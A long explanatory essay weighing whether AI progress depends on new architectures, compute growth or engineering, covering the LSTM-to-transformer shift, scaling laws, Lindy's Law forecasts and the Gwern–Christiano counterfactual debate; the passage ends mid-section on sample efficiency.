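# What limits AI progress: architecture ideas, engineering practice or hardware economics

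## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets a language model's parameters through repeated small corrections on large amounts of text. These models have improved very quickly since the late 2010s, and researchers disagree about why. In 2017 a team at Google published a new network design, the transformer, which within a few years replaced the LSTM as the leading design for language. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its continually updated *Trends in AI* that the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

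Which of these two developments explains what models can do now? And would progress stop if new designs stopped arriving, or if computation stopped growing? People who emphasize new designs tend to expect progress in jumps that nobody can schedule, while those who emphasize computation expect to predict progress, at least roughly, from budgets and chip supply. To weigh these views, it helps to know what the new design changed and how researchers measure improvements in design and increases in computation on the same scale.

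### From the LSTM to the transformer

An architecture is the design of a neural network: which operations it applies, in what order, and how information passes between them. It does not include the parameter values or the training text. It also does not fix the network's size, since engineers can build the same architecture with ten million parameters or a trillion.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Its memory is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, the network combines the old memory with the new token to produce the next memory, and learned filters called gates control how much old content it erases and how much new content it writes. To predict "are" and not "is" in the sentence "The letters that I left on the kitchen table are missing," the network needs a record that the subject was plural. That record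 has to survive seven more rewrites of the memory after "letters" before the network predicts "are". In a long document, it may have to survive thousands.

Attention removes the relay. In an attention layer each position in the text draws directly on earlier positions, weighted by relevance. For every position the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, which represents the kind of information that would help at this position; a key, which represents the kind of information the position has to offer; and a value, which is the information itself. The layer multiplies the query at one position against the key at every position it may draw on, and gets a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper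 that introduced the transformer, write this as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query at "table" scores 3 against "letters", 1 against "left" and 0 against "kitchen", and ignore the other words. Softmax gives "letters" a weight of about 84%, "left" 11% and "kitchen" 4%. The plural subject reaches the prediction in one step, however many words lie in between.

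Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. It also stores keys and values for each new token, so its memory use grows with the text, while an LSTM's memory stays the same size.

Translation systems used attention before 2017, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network (a type of network, including LSTMs, that reads a sequence one step at a time). Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part. Their model, the transformer, alternates attention layers with simple feed-forward layers that process each position separately.

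The gain in training speed follows from that removal. During training the whole text is already available, and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. An LSTM cannot compute its memory at token 1,000 until it has the memory at token 999, which needs the one at 998, and so on back to the start: a thousand steps in strict order. An attention layer has no such chain. It takes its input from the layer below, which has already processed every position, so it can work on all thousand at once. To stop the network from copying the answer, the designers mask the later positions, setting their scores to minus infinity so that their weights come out as zero. One pass through the network then yields a thousand predictions to learn from. (When a finished transformer writes, it still produces one token after another, because each new token depends on the last.)

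Graphics processors, or GPUs, are good at this kind of work, which consists of many multiplications done at the same time. The larger model in the 2017 paper trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation. The best earlier system scored 26.4 and used about three times as much computation. The contrast between a new design and more computation is less clear than it seems, because part of what made the transformer a better design was that it let people use more hardware.

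### How error falls with computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token of training text. Running the network forward takes two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes the other four. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The larger 2017 transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly twenty million times as much as that transformer.

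Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many transformers of different sizes and found that error fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. The form most useful here is

L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and C is training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. The number a sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and b, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss approaches the floor as compute grows. Each time compute grows by a given factor, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by a fixed percentage.

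For example, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small modern transformers and fitted E = 1.9, a = 86.2 and b = 0.093. These values give the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gap above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 4.70 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.26 | 4.16 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.83 | 3.73 |

Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the gap by about 19%. At a loss of 4.70, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 110; at 3.73, it is about 1 in 42. On this curve, halving the gap takes roughly 1,700 times more compute, or between four and five years of fivefold annual growth.

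A scaling law describes past training runs and is not guaranteed to hold far beyond them. Loss is also only a stand-in for what people care about. A model that predicts text better usually does better at other tasks too, but the formula does not predict which abilities will appear or when.

### Putting a better method on the same scale

A laboratory can lower a model's loss by using more compute or by finding a better method. To compare the two, researchers express the benefit of the better method as an amount of compute. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues measure how well a model performs with the improvement at some level of compute, estimate how much compute a model without it would need to do as well,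 and take the ratio.

The change from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling is a good worked example because one can do the whole calculation by hand. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose test model was named Chinchilla, found that this gave models too little training text, and that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules and assume that the 2022 law predicts the loss correctly. The example here uses a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023.

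Under the 2020 rule, that budget trains a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens of text, with a predicted loss of 2.22. Under the 2022 rule, a model of about 3 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens reaches the same loss with only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is the larger budget divided by the smaller, or about 3.7, with no change in architecture. Because the measure applies to any improvement in method, an estimate of "algorithmic progress" may include a good deal that did not come from architecture ideas.

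Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found that the same advice gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and of 4 for models on the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. This is a scale-dependent gain, meaning that its size changes with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues report a much stronger version of this pattern for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

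When a method's efficiency gain depends on scale, it is hard to divide the credit for progress between the method and the compute. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI describes the common practice of multiplying a model's training compute by its efficiency gain to get "effective compute". If a method multiplies efficiency by 4 and the budget grows fivefold, effective compute grows twentyfold, and the two contributions look separate. But if the method multiplied efficiency by only 1.75 at the old budget, part of the factor of 4 came from buying more chips, and the calculation doesn't determine whether to credit that part to the method or to the larger budget.

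If the old method stops improving at a higher loss than the new method reaches, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and the new method's compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. People disagree about whether this has happened with real architectures.

### Drivers, bottlenecks and counterfactuals

Arguments about AI progress often conflate three questions: what drove past progress, what limits it now, and what would have happened without a given idea.

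A bakery shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose its ovens can bake 1,000 loaves a day, but it starts with flour for only 100. Over ten years the owner increases the flour deliveries until there is enough for 1,200 loaves a day, and output rises from 100 to 1,000. Flour explains all of that growth, since the ovens never changed. But the ovens are now the bottleneck, and more flour would add nothing. A study that credited the ovens with none of the past growth would be accurate but a poor guide to what the owner should buy next. Now suppose that all the flour came from one miller. Without that miller, the bakery might have stayed small, or the owner might have called another miller the next morning, and nobody could tell from the sales records which would have happened.

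Unlike in the bakery, where extra flour cannot replace an oven, in AI extra compute can often make up for a worse method. The compute-equivalent gain measures how much extra compute this takes. A bottleneck in AI is therefore a matter of degree. It is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given time.

Much of the published evidence concerns drivers of progress. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) summarises a study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, in which scale alone explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is a strong result about the past, but almost all language models of those years were transformers, and a factor that hardly varies within a sample cannot explain differences within it, even if it is necessary.

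Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that research can be held back by a lack of ideas, compute or engineering, and that the scarce one changes over time. By his account, some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly. That constraint had eased by 2017, and he said no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Sutskever thinks ideas are now scarce again. That is a judgement about the present by someone whose company is betting on it, so one can accept his history without accepting this conclusion.

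The counterfactual question is the hardest, because nobody can rerun 2017 without the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues name three earlier designs, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, that were also meant to reduce step-by-step computation, using convolution rather than attention. Several groups were therefore working on the same problem at the same time. That makes a long delay without the transformer less likely, but it does not show that any of the rival designs would have scaled as well. An idea can account for an enormous gain and still have saved the field only a year or two, if someone else was about to find it.

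These questions have four competing answers. The first is that architectures are replaceable. Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that if transformers stalled, laboratories would turn to the alternatives they already have and scaling would resume. The opposing view is that a single missing idea can hold up the whole field, however much it spends. The economic position is that cheaper chips and larger budgets set the pace. Its best-known statement is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which attributes the success of general methods to the falling cost of computation. The engineering position is that the pace depends on how well organisations tune models, measure results, curate data and keep large training runs stable, and on the culture that makes them good at it.

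## The case that another architecture would take over if transformers stalled

In a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to people who think that language models can never reach human-level general intelligence (AGI), and that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered "Probably so" to the question in his title, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Alexander leaves open whether language models will be enough, but argues that if they aren't, a replacement may well come soon enough that nobody should count on a long delay.

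He claims that in the past, new paradigms let scaling continue when an old one could no longer efficiently turn more compute into better results. Language models still do this efficiently, so laboratories don't need a successor and won't risk pursuing one. If transformers stalled, he expects "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try the proposals they already have. Scaling would then continue from where it stopped.

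Alexander argues that progress would restart quickly because the chips are already there. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. If a new design were invented in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could train it with enormous compute almost at once. He therefore recommends forecasting AI by extending the current trend, even for people who doubt that transformers can sustain it.

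"Paradigm" here covers more than architecture. Alexander's landmarks after 2017 are training on human feedback, which made chatbots possible in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024, which has a model write out intermediate steps and so use more compute on each answer. Both kept the transformer, so while they support the idea that the field finds new ways to use compute, they are little evidence of how easily it could replace one architecture with another.

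The switch from LSTMs to the transformer is the obvious example of one architecture replacing another, but it fits the argument only loosely. Vaswani and colleagues offered the transformer as a design that trained faster and translated better, not as a way out of a stall. Google also already had a working design in 2017 and still tried another, which counts against the claim that laboratories look elsewhere only when they must. But that experiment was small, and a similar one at today's scale costs vastly more, so laboratories have plausibly become more cautious.

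### A forecast from age alone

How soon might a successor appear? Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted longer will probably go on for longer. Let "age" be the time since the last advance of a given size. Then

P(wait longer than t) = age / (age + t)

The usual derivation assumes that today is a random moment in the transformer's period of dominance, so the share of that period already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the dominance to last at least t more years, that share must be no more than age / (age + t), where age is the length of the period so far. The probability of this is also age / (age + t).

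The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of something equally important arriving within three more years is 25%, because the chance of a longer wait is 9/(9+3), or 75%. The chance of a successor rises to 50% within nine years, 75% within 27 and 90% within 81. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen years old, so the same calculation gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within five years and four months. He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

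The arithmetic is right, but the rule has several versions. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that either the median or the mean of the remaining time can always equal the age, but not both. Alexander's figures follow from the median version, in which the mean is infinite. Ord also describes a model by the essayist Nassim Taleb in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low and the thing ends. Applied to a nine-year-old paradigm, the three versions give quite different answers:

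| Version of the rule | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Mean further wait equals age | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Median further wait equals age | 3 years | 9 years |
| Taleb's random drift | 7 years | 27 years |

The derivation has a deeper problem. The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, examined the same formula, which the astrophysicist Richard Gott had published in 1993. Caves agrees that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, so something picked at random has an even chance of being in its first half if nobody knows its age. Once its age is known, only things that reached that age are relevant. How much longer they last depends on how long things of that kind usually last, which can't be inferred from the random-moment assumption.

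An example from Caves shows how much this can matter. The Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 1917 and not again until 2005. In 1996 the formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that they were as likely as any other club to win each year gives 26%. Caves would use the formula only where a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale.

Ord is less critical of the rule. Suppose somebody guesses that each person's remaining years will equal their current age, and does this once for every year of every life. Half the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of human lifespans. But the guesses for children will be far too low and those for the old far too high, so the rule can be well calibrated overall and still badly wrong about a particular case. Ord also notes that Gott's argument for the rule depends on knowing nothing about the thing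 in question except its age.

Alexander accepts part of this. In a companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he recommends the rule for "conditions of true ignorance" and prefers a model of the underlying process where one exists. When he considers the paradigms themselves, he also takes into account that new ideas may get harder to find while fields gain researchers, two effects he thinks usually cancel out. Because AI has gained researchers unusually fast and will soon gain AI systems that do research, he treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait. He may be right, but this is a judgement about AI research that the formula does not support.

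Each forecast also rests on a single observation, the time since one chosen event. In 2018, when the transformer was one year old, a forecaster using this rule would have given 89% odds of an equally important successor by 2026, and by Alexander's own count none has come. This is a harsh test, because the rule always predicts a quick successor just after a landmark. The forecast depends just as much on which landmark is chosen. If chain of thought counts as an advance of the right size, the clock restarts in 2024 and the chance of another such advance reaches 25% in eight months. If the real breakthrough was adding attention to translation networks in 2014, reaching 25% takes four years. If the idea is traced to related work in 1991, it takes almost twelve.

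A successor to the transformer might arrive on schedule and still not supply what Alexander's opponents think language models lack. The formula covers any advance as large as the transformer. If only half of such advances would fill the gap, the 25% falls to roughly 12%.

The Lindy estimate also cannot support the claim that a stall would last only months. If transformers stopped improving in 2028 with no successor in sight, the paradigm would be eleven years old, and the formula would give a 4% chance of a successor within six months. Alexander could fairly reply that nobody searched hard while scaling worked, so the years without a successor are weak evidence about how long a determined search would take. But the case for a short stall would then depend on the quality of the existing proposals for a successor.

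### Attention before the transformer

The transformer's own history is the best evidence that useful proposals accumulate before anyone needs them.

In 2014 most neural translation systems converted a source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and then wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the fixed length limited these systems' performance. They kept the recurrent network but added attention, which let it search the source sentence for the relevant parts each time it produced a word. On English-to-French translation their system did about as well as the best phrase-based software, which researchers had refined over many years. This episode fits Alexander's pattern better than 2017 does, because the researchers identified a limit in the existing design and found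 a way around it.

Two years later a team at Google dropped the recurrence. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) addresses the narrow task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model uses attention to match words in one sentence with words in the other, compares the matched parts separately, and adds up the results. Like the transformer, it can process a whole sentence in parallel. It got 86.3% of the test questions right, matching the best earlier LSTM-based system while using about a ninth as many parameters. When the team also let the words within each sentence attend to one another, accuracy rose to 86.8%.

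Most of what made the transformer distinctive was therefore in print a year before it. But the discoveries were not independent. Parikh and colleagues built on the 2014 paper, and one of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*. This looks like one line of research in which each step made the next easier to see. That is good evidence that somebody would soon have taken the next step, but weaker evidence that a separate group would have arrived at the same place. The writer Gwern Branwen and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have debated how much a field can lose by lacking one idea.

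The oldest precursor came from a different line. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, compared linear attention, a family of layers with a fixed-size memory, with networks that Schmidhuber had described between 1991 and 1993. The connection takes one line of algebra. Remove the softmax from an attention layer, and its output for a query q becomes

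Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼ kⱼᵀ) q

On the left, the layer keeps every past key k and value v, as in ordinary attention. On the right, it adds each key-value pair to a single matrix as it processes the text, then multiplies that matrix by the query. Both sides give the same answer, but the matrix on the right stays the same size however long the text is.

Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers, networks from the early 1990s, already worked like the right-hand side. A "slow" network was trained to change the "fast" weights of a second network while reading its input, and it made each change by adding the product of two lists of numbers, which researchers would now call keys and values. Schlag and colleagues call the two methods formally equivalent, apart from normalisation (the step that keeps the weights in proportion). Schmidhuber has an interest in claiming priority, but anyone can check the algebra.

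This helps Alexander's case, since a close relative of attention was available 26 years before the transformer. But it also shows that a promising proposal can sit unused for decades. The equivalence covers only attention without softmax. The transformer uses softmax, so it has to keep its growing store of keys and values. The 1990s design had a weakness that the transformer does not share.

### Does one technology reliably replace another?

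Alexander's picture resembles an older theory of technological change. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that a method brings exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, at which point a new approach takes over and growth continues. For his main example, computing, he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that growth had continued through five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Innovation researchers usually picture such a succession as a series of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit, and a new curve begins.

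Computing is an impressive example, but Kurzweil chose a field in which successors had kept arriving. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a case in which they stopped, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander says the record still stands because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything better. The best answer to this example is probably that AI companies have far stronger reasons to pay for a successor. But that answer makes succession depend on funding, and a long stall could make investors less willing to provide it just when laboratories needed it.

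Researchers have also tested the S-curve theory on groups of technologies. The usual version predicts that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets and found no single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. In lighting, gas discharge lamps stagnated and lost their lead to arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Sood and Tellis report that after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2011), they examined 36 technologies and found that rivals often overtook each other more than once, and that many coexisted without one displacing the other.

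If AI architectures behave like this, a laboratory that saw transformers stop improving could not tell whether the design had reached its limit or was between jumps. It might abandon transformers shortly before someone fixed them, or it might combine them with a newer design, as developers of today's hybrid models combine full and linear attention. Plateaus may also depend on where people put their effort. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, ask why technologies should follow regular curves at all if entrepreneurs' choices largely shape them.

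*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), a larger study, compared several forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets. A model of irregular jumps separated by irregular waits predicted better than the standard smooth curves. Newer technologies improved faster than older ones, which supports Alexander's view. But where more technologies competed, each advanced in smaller steps with longer waits between them. One possible explanation in the paper is that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers. If transformers stalled, laboratories trying a dozen replacements would also divide their resources, which could slow the handover.

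These studies mostly measured physical products, such as lamps, displays and storage devices. A laboratory can test a small neural network much faster than a manufacturer can bring out a new lamp, so the waits in AI could be much shorter. The finding that applies best to AI is that replacement is common but does not follow a timetable.

### Proposals that work at scale

The main objection to Alexander is that laboratories have many proposed alternatives to the transformer, but these may not work at scale. If laboratories have mostly ignored them, as Alexander thinks, they also have little idea how the alternatives would perform at a thousand times the compute.

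The 2016 attention model, one of the two precursors, matched the best system on its task while using almost no information about word order. In one test pair, the first sentence described horses pulling a carriage that held people and a dog, and the second described horses riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. Both versions of the model concluded that the second sentence followed from the first. Such a flaw barely lowers the score on a benchmark where matching words usually gives the right answer, but it would severely impair a model that has to write coherent text. Vaswani and colleagues fixed it a year later by giving the network a signal for each word's position, so the solution was easy once somebody built a model that needed it.

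Fast weight programmers have a harder problem. Schlag and colleagues show that a fixed-size memory can store only so many key-value pairs before they start to interfere. Retrieving a value cleanly requires its key to be at right angles to all the others, and a space of d dimensions has room for at most d such keys. A memory with 64-dimensional keys can therefore hold at most 64 pairs without interference, while a long document contains tens of thousands of tokens. Tests on short sequences would not reveal this limit. Schlag and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the network corrects the value already stored under a key instead of only adding to it. This uses the memory more efficiently but does not increase its capacity.

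The stock of alternative architectures is even harder to judge because some gains depend on scale. A design that matches the transformer in small tests may fall behind as compute grows, and one that trails at first may catch up. Labs can run progressively larger tests, but each one is expensive near the frontier, and extrapolating from them can still mislead. The chips already installed also narrow the choice. A design that has to read strictly in order, as the LSTM does, could not make full use of the compute that Alexander expects to be available.

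Alexander's argument requires only one proposal to work. As an invented example, if laboratories have twenty candidates and each has an independent 10% chance of scaling, the probability that at least one succeeds is 88%. If each has a 2% chance, the probability is 33%. But independence is doubtful, because many of the best-known alternatives replace the transformer's growing store with a fixed-size memory and so share the limit that Schlag and colleagues describe. If that limit stops one from scaling, it may stop most of them. Twenty such candidates might therefore offer no better odds than three or four independent ones.

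Another architecture could help if transformers stalled because of their design. But if developers had run out of good training text, a new architecture would face the same shortage unless it learned more from each word. Alexander's argument is strongest if the stall has an architectural cause and comes while money is still plentiful. Even then, "a few months" would be enough only if one of the early candidates worked.

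## The case that one missing idea can hold up the field

In 2021, as part of a long online debate about whether AI would advance smoothly or in leaps, Gwern and Christiano argued over what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, said he would be surprised if one new idea turned an algorithm that wasn't scaling into one that was. He thought the switch from LSTMs to transformers had too small a measured effect to count as an example, but Gwern thought it was just such a case.

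### The world without the transformer

Gwern pointed out that people had rarely trained LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters. He attributed this to poor scaling, citing a 2020 comparison by Kaplan and colleagues in which LSTMs gained little from growing past that size. He also cited a speech recognition study in which transformers were about twice as efficient as LSTMs at reducing error and had a better scaling exponent (0.197 versus 0.167).

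He then extended the two speech curves over another 36,400-fold increase in compute, roughly the difference between those small models and OpenAI's GPT-3. At that point an LSTM would need six to seven times as much compute as a transformer. Taken alone, this estimate supports Christiano's view, because with compute growing fivefold a year, a disadvantage of that size delays a field by little more than a year. Gwern considered it a lower bound, because the speech models' loss of 0.32 was already close to the floor of 0.30, which left little room for any design to show an advantage. Another participant tried to work out the transformer's speedup from the translation results in the 2017 paper and got answers ranging from no speedup to more than 300-fold, depending on the method.

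Gwern's main argument was a hypothetical in which OpenAI tried to build GPT-3 as a recurrent network. It would have spent $10 million, seen the project fail, and stopped. Google, Facebook and the Chinese laboratories would have had no success to copy. The later revival of very simple feed-forward networks would probably not have happened either, since researchers arrived at those by removing parts from transformers. People would have said that recurrent networks had worked pretty well, but that going further would take new approaches or decades of growth in compute. The field would have become what Gwern called a "mature technology", as aviation did after the 1950s, although forecasters had expected speeds to keep rising. He thought this was easy to see, because no recurrent network that scaled well had appeared.

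Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual that way, because it depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked. This seems right, because after 2017 many of the people who might have repaired recurrent networks were working on transformers. The lack of a good recurrent network by 2021 is therefore weak evidence of what they would have achieved if they had had no alternative.

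Christiano also asked which idea Gwern was removing, since researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs before 2017. Gwern could have meant that nobody proposed attention in 2014, that somebody proposed it but everyone else ignored it, or that translation systems used it widely but nobody thought of letting the words of a single text attend to one another. Christiano said he might accept the consequences Gwern described in some of these cases, but he would then find the premise implausible and the conclusion less interesting.

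The last version comes closest to supposing only that the 2017 paper was never written, but the historical record is against it because Parikh and colleagues had already let the words within a sentence attend to one another in 2016. Removing all work on attention from 2014 onwards would make a long plateau much more believable, but Gwern's claim was about the absence of one design rather than a whole line of research.

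Gwern is right only if modest changes could not have fixed recurrent networks, no other group was close to a parallel design based on attention, and investors would have lost interest before anyone found an alternative. Another participant recalled that Gwern had once expected recurrent and convolutional networks to keep working well with minor changes. Christiano's account requires only that one similar design would have worked well enough to keep investors funding the field. The number of groups working on the problem in 2016 and 2017 makes his account of the transformer more likely, but it doesn't show how much worse the substitute would have been.

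Christiano described a case that would worry him, in which existing methods stop improving at 10²⁵ FLOP while researchers have 10³⁰ available, and a new idea then speeds things up more than tenfold. Progress would then be very sudden. He doubted this would happen because he thought fields usually become more efficient and progress more smoothly as they grow.

Gwern makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on the transformer. In a comment quoted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he writes that "Progress is made out of stacked sigmoids", or S-curves. In Gwern's view, progress stops if nobody finds the next curve. His example is the board game Go. Programs that relied on searching through possible games had stagnated before DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks, and in 2021 programs using search alone were still far weaker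 than the best human players.

Go is a better example than the LSTM in one respect, because computers had become much faster without making the old method succeed. But it has the same weakness as the LSTM example, since few people had a reason to keep improving search on its own after AlphaGo. Alexander agreed that each new curve matters, but said progress can still be gradual and predictable if a field keeps producing new curves.

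### What researchers think is missing now

Researchers make a similar argument about the future as about 2017. Some say today's language models can never reach human-level intelligence, however far companies scale them. Others say only that a better approach exists. A language model that reached human level would refute the first claim but not the second.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, holds an extreme version of the view that AI is missing a key idea. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he writes that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He thinks they are the wrong class of algorithm, so further training and better tools won't get them there. He expects somebody to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that could take up almost any task the way a person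 does. He roughly guesses that human-level AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet humans later used the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, so Byrnes concludes that researchers have yet to discover at least one very powerful learning algorithm.

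This is a good argument that something better is possible, but a weaker one that anyone will find it soon. Byrnes himself notes that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't produced it. Two quite different algorithms might also reach the same abilities, so the argument doesn't show that language models will fail, and Byrnes says he won't defend that part of his view in the essay.

His resource estimates are just as unusual. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. He thinks superintelligence would be at most about 30 person-years of research away once the new method did anything impressive. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he adds that such a system, unlike language models, wouldn't depend on training data for its capabilities.

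If Byrnes is right, chip prices and budgets barely affect when this kind of AI arrives. He says the bottleneck is researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. Alexander also thinks a new paradigm may come soon, but he assumes that laboratories will need their enormous stock of chips to exploit it.

The low compute estimate rests on an argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what AGI requires. That bound applies to a program that uses its hardware about as efficiently as the brain uses neurons, and the first working version might be far less efficient. Byrnes also discusses a related objection, that the earliest human-level systems may barely run on the world's largest clusters, whatever later versions need.

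An obvious objection to Byrnes is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, but he lists some ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2021 debate, argued that when thousands of people contribute to a technology, their many small advances usually average out into fairly steady progress. He said this had been true of computer science too, so a giant leap from one algorithm would be an extra coincidence. Rob Bensinger, another participant, argued that a powerful algorithm that needs little compute is either within reach or not, and that we can't tell which from the history of ships and bridges.

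I think Shulman's argument is the better guide to what will probably happen, because far more people are looking for better AI than were looking for a better suitcase. But Bensinger is right that the argument can't rule anything out.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn to predict text, while people and animals learn how the physical world behaves. He wants to build systems around world models, which learn largely from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted. He has left Meta to work on them at his own company.

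Sutskever takes a more moderate position. In the interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said research now has to lead again. Companies liked scaling because adding data and compute to a known recipe reliably gave a better model, which made it a safer investment than research, whose results nobody can guarantee. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. At fivefold annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes about three years.

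According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that current methods will keep bringing improvements and progress won't stall, but "something important" will still be missing. This is a problem for Alexander's view, which expects laboratories to search in earnest once the old paradigm stops producing gains. If models keep improving anyway, most laboratories may never have that reason to search, and the work would be left to a few companies like Sutskever's.

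Two others make the weaker claim that something better than the transformer exists, which does not imply that transformers will stop improving. Llion Jones, who co-authored the transformer paper and later co-founded Sakana AI, thinks the field may be stuck in a local minimum. In optimization, that is a point where every small step makes things worse, even though a much better point lies further away. A new design can therefore lose to the transformer in early tests simply because nobody has spent years refining it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is betting that somebody will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs.

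Only Jones and Altman focus mainly on architecture. Byrnes wants a different learning algorithm, LeCun wants models to learn from different data towards a different goal, and Sutskever is concerned with how well models apply what they learn. A laboratory could replace every attention layer in its models without addressing any of these three concerns.

### Learning from less, and learning on the job

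One of the two limits that critics of language models often name is sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of data. Sutskever told Patel that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes.

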